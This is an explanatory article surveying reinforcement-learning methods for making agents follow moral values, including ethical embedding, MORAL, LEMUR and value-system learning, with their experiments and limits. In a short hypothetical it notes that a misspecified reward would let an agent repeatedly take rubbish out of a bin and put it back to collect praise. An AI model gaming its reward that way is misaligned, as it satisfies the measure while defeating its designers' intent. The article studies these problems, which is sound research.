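The proof starts with two objectives. Let π be the lexicographically best policy, and give the lower objective a weight of 1. Any policy ρ that does worse than π on the higher objective can make up for it only by gaining on the lower one. Policy π beats all such policies if the higher objective has a weight greater than

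$$\max_{\rho}\ \frac{V_{\text{low}}^{\rho}-V_{\text{low}}^{\pi}}{V_{\text{high}}^{\pi}-V_{\text{high}}^{\rho}},$$

which is the largest gain per unit of loss. Among policies that tie on the higher objective, the positive weight on the lower one picks the best. For a third, higher-ranked objective, the proof merges the first two into a single weighted reward and repeats the argument, and so on up the list. Finiteness matters because with infinitely many policies the losses could shrink towards zero, and the ratio might have no maximum.

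*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the observation that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for tasks like obeying Isaac Asimov's ranked Laws of Robotics. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't make them easy to find. The 2022 paper's algorithms learn to maximise the first reward, then the second among the policies that maximise the first, and so on, so nobody has to work out the weights beforehand. The practical advantage of ethical embedding is that it works with any ordinary learning algorithm once the weights are known.

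To find the weights, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute the part of the hull that belongs to positive weights and sort its policies lexicographically, which puts the ethical policy first. They then use a linear program, which optimises under linear constraints, to search for positive weights that give this policy a higher total than every other policy on the hull, keeping the weight on achievement at 1. Because they assume that rewards cost the designer something, the program also minimises the ethical policy's weighted total.

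### A car that ranks safety first

Their main example is a car on a small grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy ground. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The car earns 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. It loses 10 comfort points for driving over a bump and 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian. The pedestrians choose their routes partly at random.

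The hull contains 14 policies. In the order achievement, comfort and safety, the ethical policy has the value (6, 0, 0), while the policy that maximizes only achievement has the value (10, −20, −7.5). It arrives four steps sooner than the ethical policy, but drives over two bumps and hits an average of 0.75 pedestrians per trip. The linear program returned weights of (1, 0.75, 0.55), and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the ethical policy.

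Safety ranks first but has the lowest weight, because the weights measure how much reward is enough to outweigh the gains from acting unethically in this particular environment, not how important the values are. Other weights would also work. The ethical policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so its weighted total is 6 whatever weights those two values have, and the program does not favor one sufficient pair of weights over another.

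This makes it risky to reuse the weights elsewhere. With these numbers, the car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bump. On a street where it had to do one or the other, with nothing else at stake, the car would hit the pedestrian. The designer would have to run the algorithm again for the new street.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, published in *Artificial Intelligence*. They again use a car with these three values, and find that its ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

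### Computing cost and several agents

Computing the hull takes nearly all of the running time. The 2023 paper reports times for WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each objective. With seven cells along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program took about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives. Re-ranking the values therefore takes almost no extra time, because the hull stays the same.

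These times reflect growth in the number of states as well as objectives, because each new objective multiplies the number of states by seven, from 2,401 with four objectives to 823,543 with seven. Almost all the settings with more than seven objectives exceeded the 10-hour limit. This method would probably be too slow for an agent with a separate reward for each of the ten basic human values in the standard inventory, except in very small environments.

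The team has also extended the single-value method to several agents. In their test game, agents of unequal ability gather apples to survive and can add apples to a shared donation box or take them from it. Once the team had embedded the value of beneficence, the agents learned separately when to give and when to take, and they all survived. The goal is an ethical equilibrium, in which every agent behaves ethically and none would get more reward by changing its policy alone.

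Two later papers replace the exact calculation with an approximate one, including for several agents: *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) and *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025). The original proof relies on an exact hull, so it does not automatically cover these versions.

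### What the guarantee covers

The theorems take the moral rewards as given, so a badly specified reward leads to an agent that behaves badly but still counts as "ethical" by definition. For example, if the agent in the civility game could take rubbish out of the bin and put it back in, the policy that receives the most praise would do so repeatedly.

The 2022 theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists. If the agent had to break a norm to collect the most praise, the ethical reward would let one fully praiseworthy act cancel one violation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude contradictory norms for a similar reason. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they reason that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. Excluding contradictory norms leaves out the trolley cases for which Ecoffet and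 Lehman built their voting systems.

Even in a suitable environment, the guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which the agent still has to find. Q-learning finds it in a finite environment if it trains for long enough, but the smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. In the civility game with a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy's total is 2.294 and the regimented policy's is 2.282, so a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily settle on the wrong one. The agent is also free to violate norms while it learns about the penalties, which is harmless in a simulation but would not be on a street.

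All these values are averages over episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, show how much an average can hide about individual episodes. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent used linear weights, and another used a penalty that adjusts itself until the average number of kills meets a target. A third maximised a score calculated separately for each episode, in which points from the game stopped counting once the agent had killed more than one animal.

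The three agents had similar average returns, between 34.2 and 35.3. But the agent with per-episode scoring killed more than one animal in 0.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.3 per cent for the adjustable penalty and 13.8 per cent for the linear weights. The linear agent's return was slightly higher, so part of its higher killing rate may reflect a more permissive trade-off. The gap persisted in a second task, which limited cutting wood, although one of the three training runs there collapsed.

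This is a smaller problem for ethical embedding than it first appears. A total made up only of penalties can average zero only if no episode that can occur contains a violation. The ethical policies for the civility game and the car therefore obey the norm every time. In Craftax, too, the strictest linear weights brought violations close to zero, with a return about 16 per cent lower than the unconstrained agent's.

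Averages become misleading when some violations are unavoidable, or when one reward combines penalties and praise. The 2023 version allows the second case, because each value has a single reward that is positive for praiseworthy acts and negative for blameworthy ones. Suppose helping someone earns 1 point and hurting someone loses 1. A policy that helps three people and hurts one scores 2, which beats the score of 1 for a policy that helps one person and hurts nobody.

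### Achievement, context and reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this approach to the two others they examine, by Abel and colleagues and by Noothigattu and colleagues, because separate moral rewards make clear what it means to call a policy moral and leave room for different kinds of moral reasons. But they object to treating achievement as a moral value, since an agent's success at its own task looks more like self-interest. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes put its task ahead of what is morally better.

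Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take achievement from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values and require it to rank below some higher standard, such as avoiding harm, because the end doesn't justify the means. That rule protects only the values ranked above achievement. If the car ranked achievement above comfort, it would drive over any number of bumps to save one step, which few people would call immoral. But if honesty took comfort's place, the agent would tell any lie that saved it a step. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection is therefore right in general, but it doesn't apply to the published car example, where achievement ranks last.

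If achievement ranks strictly last, the car cannot accept even a slight risk to a pedestrian in order to reach its destination. This works in the experiment, where the car can arrive without any risk. But every trip on a real street carries some risk, so the best policy under the same ranking would be to stay parked if that were safer.

Knoks and Slavkovik's second objection applies to any fixed ranking. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. In other situations, keeping a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. Most philosophers accept that the relative importance of moral considerations can change with the situation, but a fixed ranking can't reflect this. A designer could put some of the context into the rewards, for example by giving a welfare reward only when someone is in serious danger. But the designer would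 then have to anticipate the situations that matter, and would be making the moral judgments through the rewards instead of the ranking.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds an agent that learns which facts are reasons for which obligations. Her example is a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. If the robot doesn't try to rescue someone who is drowning, a "moral judge" tells it which reason it missed, and the robot adds a rule. The judge could be a group of people with a stake in the system. Feedback can also teach the robot which obligation takes priority when two conflict. Separate components block forbidden actions and carry out rescues.

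Priorities in this design apply to particular reasons instead of whole values, and the robot can cite the reason it acted on. Dargasz tested a prototype in simulated bridge worlds, with a program acting as the judge, and found that the prototype learned its obligations and acted on them. She also discusses a weakness of the framework, which is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. Methods based on expected reward take both into account from the start.

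## MORAL: norms learned from demonstrations and a few comparisons

Dargasz's robot learns its obligations from a judge who corrects it. The agent in *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), also learns from people, but it learns rewards and weights instead of rules. The method infers the moral rewards from demonstrations, then finds the weights by having a person compare pairs of the agent's own attempts. A designer therefore doesn't have to write the moral rewards by hand, as ethical embedding requires, or choose the weight on the norm, as in the Pac-Man experiment.

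### A reward for each demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning must choose among many reward functions that would explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy equally good. The maximum-entropy approach assumes that a demonstrator's probability of producing a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one episode) rises exponentially with its reward. It selects the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

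MORAL uses an adversarial version, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy π that imitates the demonstrator. The other gives each action in each state a number $f(s,a)$, and uses it to estimate the probability that the action came from the demonstrator and not the imitator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The imitator's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is higher for actions that the second network classifies as the demonstrator's. As the imitation improves, the second network has to detect subtler differences. When training ends, Peschl and colleagues keep *f* as that demonstrator's reward function. They repeat the process for each demonstrator, so two demonstrators yield a vector of two rewards.

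These rewards have no common scale, the same problem that led Ecoffet and Lehman to use voting. Peschl and colleagues divide each reward by the size of the return that its own imitator earns. This cancels out the scale, as dividing by the spread does in variance voting.

### Weights from comparisons

The agent now trains on a weighted sum of the rewards. Nobody has specified the weights, so the program keeps a probability distribution over them, initially uniform over all non-negative weight vectors of length 1 or less. It then repeats three steps.

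1. It averages the weights over the distribution and trains the agent for a while on the resulting reward.
2. It shows a person two of the agent's recent trajectories, and the person picks the better one.
3. It updates the distribution in light of the answer.

The update needs a model of how people answer. Peschl and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

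$$p(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid\mathbf{w})=\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}+e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_2)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the vector of total rewards in trajectory τ, and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is its weighted sum. Someone with weights **w** will usually prefer the trajectory with the higher sum, but may well choose the other if the sums are close. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after *n* answers $q_1,\dots,q_n$ is

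$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid q_1,\dots,q_n)\propto p(\mathbf{w})\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(q_t\mid\mathbf{w}).$$

Suppose only two weight vectors are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and both are equally likely. The person sees one trajectory worth (3, 1) and another worth (1, 2), and prefers the first. Under the weights (0.8, 0.2), the weighted sums are 2.6 and 1.2, so the probability of this preference was 0.80. Under (0.2, 0.8), the sums are 1.4 and 1.8, and the probability was 0.40. The odds move from even to about 2 to 1 in favour of (0.8, 0.2), and the average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). The agent trains on the new average until the next question.

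If both rewards were 10 times as large, the same answer would move the odds to about 56 to 1, and one mistaken answer could nearly rule out the correct weights. This is the main reason for normalising the rewards.

To avoid wasting questions, the program looks for pairs that would be informative whichever way the person answers. It gives each pair the score

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1-p(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid\mathbf{w})],\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[1-p(\tau_2\succ\tau_1\mid\mathbf{w})]\big)$$

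and asks about the pair with the highest score. Each term measures how much of the current distribution one of the two answers would rule out. The pair in the example scores 0.40. A pair worth (3, 2) and (1, 1) scores only 0.19, because the first trajectory is better under any weights and the answer is predictable.

Taken literally, the rule gives two trajectories with identical rewards the highest possible score, 0.5, although comparing them teaches the program nothing. Peschl and colleagues estimate the distribution by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a simpler one, $\min(1, e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)-\mathbf{r}(\tau_2))})$. Such a pair scores 0 under that formula, so the problem disappears if the question-picking step also uses it.

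### What the weighted sum does to the demonstrators' behaviour

Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights that sum to 1, the best policy has the smallest weighted sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences from the demonstrators' behaviour. The theorem assumes that every reward comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and that the agent gets a small bonus for varied behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It becomes very large if the agent often does something that a demonstrator would almost never do.

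In a deterministic environment, the theorem implies that the agent takes each trajectory with a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the demonstrators' probabilities. MORAL therefore tends towards behaviour that all the demonstrators find normal. Suppose one demonstrator takes one route half the time and the other takes it 0.5 per cent of the time, while both take a second route 10 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.05 and 0.1, so the agent takes the second route twice as often as the first. An ordinary average would favour the first route.

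### Emergency

The first test, Emergency, takes place on a 6 by 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. Each episode lasts 75 steps. The researchers wrote a reward of 0.1 for each step the agent spends at the extinguisher. The reward for saving people came from 50 demonstrations by a program they had trained to save as many as possible. In place of a person, another program answered 25 questions about which of two trajectories was better. It chose the one with more people saved or, if these were equal, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

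Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method that trains a single reward model entirely on comparisons.

| | MORAL | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps at the fire, out of 75 | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | none |
| Hand-written reward for the fire | yes | no |

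The last two rows make the comparison uneven. MORAL started with a reward for each objective and only had to find the weights, while the other method had to learn both objectives from the answers. The other method could learn about the fire only from pairs in which the agent had saved equally many people. The extra 975 comparisons were meant to make up for this, but the result mostly shows how much prior information helps. MORAL's results on their own are fairer evidence. It reached a reasonable trade-off after 10 questions, saving everyone but spending less time at the fire than it did after 25.

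### Delivery

Delivery is a larger test on a 16 by 16 grid. In 50 steps, the agent can deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, with 12 opportunities for each. It breaks any of the 8 vases it steps on. Deliveries have a hand-written reward. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases.

The program that answered the questions had a target ratio for the three activities, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned, and chose whichever trajectory came closer to it. The researchers tried every combination of 1, 2 and 3, with 25 questions in each run. Most of the trained agents matched the target ratio almost exactly, and few did worse than another agent on all three activities. This is better evidence than the Emergency result because the same demonstrations produced many different trade-offs. It also suggests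 that the Bradley-Terry model can work even when the judge doesn't fit it, since closeness to a ratio is not a weighted sum of rewards.

When the questions used informative pairs, the agents came closer to the desired ratio as the number of questions rose. With random pairs they improved less, and did worse with 50 questions than with 25. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the answers with random ones, the match to the desired ratio became much worse, but replacing more did less additional damage. Even with 30 per cent random answers, informative questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers. Real people's mistakes may do more harm than random ones, because they can all be biased in the same direction.

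The single reward model also did worse than MORAL in Delivery, although it received 5,000 comparisons. But the researchers could not give it the same feedback as MORAL because their judge's preferences did not cover vases. They instead trained it on comparisons that favored trajectories close to MORAL's average results.

### A judge who wants broken vases

In another test, the judge always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. Peschl and colleagues used only the two rewards learned from demonstrations, without the delivery reward. Over three training runs with 25 questions each, the agent still broke fewer and fewer vases. A judge can only change the non-negative weight given to each demonstrator's reward, and because both demonstrators had avoided vases, no mixture of the two rewarded breaking them.

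Peschl and colleagues state that the protection holds only if every reward in the mixture leads to safe behaviour by itself. The delivery reward doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't account for vases. In the main experiment, agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased, which a malicious judge could have exploited.

Even that condition is not quite enough. Suppose policies A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) on the two demonstrators' rewards, and only C breaks a vase. Optimizing either reward alone gives a careful policy, but weighting them equally gives C. To rule this out, every careless policy needs a careful alternative that is at least as good on both rewards and better on one. Delivery probably met this stricter condition, since the agent could usually walk around a vase and lose little reward.

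The same mechanism would also preserve a bad habit that the demonstrators shared. If both had carelessly broken vases, no comparison could have taught the agent to value the vases. Rodriguez-Soto's team had a similar worry about learning ethics from behaviour alone.

### Limits of the method

Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers, so the experiments show that MORAL can recover norms and trade-offs that the researchers had already written down. It is unknown how well it would work with hesitant or inconsistent people. The method also lets a single judge control the trade-off and reduce a demonstrator's weight almost to zero, whereas a theory's influence under Ecoffet and Lehman's voting depends on its credence. Because the weighting is linear, no judge can obtain a compromise outside the convex hull, which Peschl and colleagues call the convex coverage set.

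The learned rewards are also fragile. When Peschl and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward functions, performance fell. They concluded that the rewards were entangled with the situations the original imitator had encountered. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with MORAL on a simulated hopping robot. MORAL's returns rose until midway through training and then declined steadily. The paper attributes the decline to rewards that stay fixed while the agent's behaviour moves away from the demonstrations.

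### Many policies instead of one

MORAL ends with one policy, so a judge who changes their mind must repeat the second stage. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) proposed training policies for many trade-offs in advance and switching between them in use. The agent would start with a default policy, watch the user's facial expression or tone of voice, and switch to another policy if the user seemed displeased. It would be hard to tell which objective had caused the displeasure. They also acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after it has done something unwelcome, and suggest that it should then explain itself and make amends. They described a framework but ran no experiments.

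LEMUR trains such a set of policies without demonstrations. Each "teacher" compares pairs of trajectories, and the program learns a separate reward model for each teacher, which it keeps updating as the agent trains. It then trains six policies that weight the teachers differently, and each person can choose among them. LEMUR did better than MORAL on three simulated movement tasks and on a task in which a robot arm closes a drawer.

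The scoring favoured LEMUR, though. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues counted only the best result from any of a method's policies. If one teacher wants speed and another wants to save energy, LEMUR's six policies can include a specialist for each, while MORAL's single policy has to serve both. The scoring doesn't explain why MORAL's returns declined. The teachers in the main experiments were simulated. In a small trial with people, two of the researchers gave 200 answers each in under half an hour. One wanted a bounding run and the other a low, calm movement, and the agent learned a gait between the two, but these objectives, like speed and saving energy, aren't moral ones.

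### Learning what people's values are

MORAL's rewards correspond to demonstrators, not to named values such as "safety" or "honesty". In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values. They assume that people broadly agree on what each value means but weight the values differently, and they call an individual's weighting a *value system*.

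Their method reverses MORAL's two stages. The program first learns what each value means from comparisons, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover an individual's weights from behaviour. It uses this order because demonstrations show only what someone likes best. If a person always picks option *a*, their choices don't show whether *b* is better than *c*. The comparisons need more detail than MORAL's because each must also include how much better one trajectory is.

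The tests used simulated agents in two environments. In Firefighters, an agent balances professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives regardless of the consequences. In Roadworld, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the meanings of these values from 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. With the learned meanings and weights, its predictions of which of two random trajectories an agent would prefer were correct more than 99 per cent of the time in Firefighters and at least 95 per cent in Roadworld.

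The program sometimes predicted well without having identified the agent's values. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. On these roads, faster routes also tend to use less fuel, so different weights lead to the same trips. The error would matter if the driver moved to a place where the fast route used more fuel.

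A whole population needs something between one value system for all and a separate one for each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) sorted people into groups with similar weights. The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. A single value system accounted for 80.7 per cent of the choices, and three groups accounted for 84.5 per cent.

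That is a small gain, and the values are questionable. The researchers, not the travellers, defined time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The single value system gave almost all its weight to comfort, perhaps because the definition left open which route was more comfortable in 28 per cent of cases, and the program could fill these in. "Comfort" may partly have become a label for whatever explained the choices. The decisions were also one-off, so there was no sequence of actions to learn.

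*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping to sequences of decisions, but returns to simulated agents. Each agent compares two trajectories, choosing which better serves each value and which it prefers overall. The program learns a shared meaning for the values, a set of groups with their own weights, and a policy for each group. It collects comparisons of new trajectories as these policies improve. Separate policies avoid MORAL's problem of a single judge when each group can be served separately, as with a navigation app. For a robot that serves everyone at once, somebody would still need to choose among the policies.

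The experiments used a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 agents and five value systems, and the car environment from Rodriguez-Soto's team, with 28 agents and 14 value systems. The learned groups matched 96.8 per cent of the agents' overall preferences in Firefighters and 90.8 per cent in the car environment. An existing method that learns several rewards from comparisons without looking for groups matched 92.2 and 89.0 per cent. The program usually found four groups in Firefighters and between four and six in the car environment, so it merged many of the 14 value systems with a modest loss of accuracy.

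It learned the values themselves less consistently. In the car environment, it correctly identified the safer trajectory 88 per cent of the time, but the more comfortable one only 75 per cent. In Firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal, although most came close. Some groups with different preferences also got the same policy.
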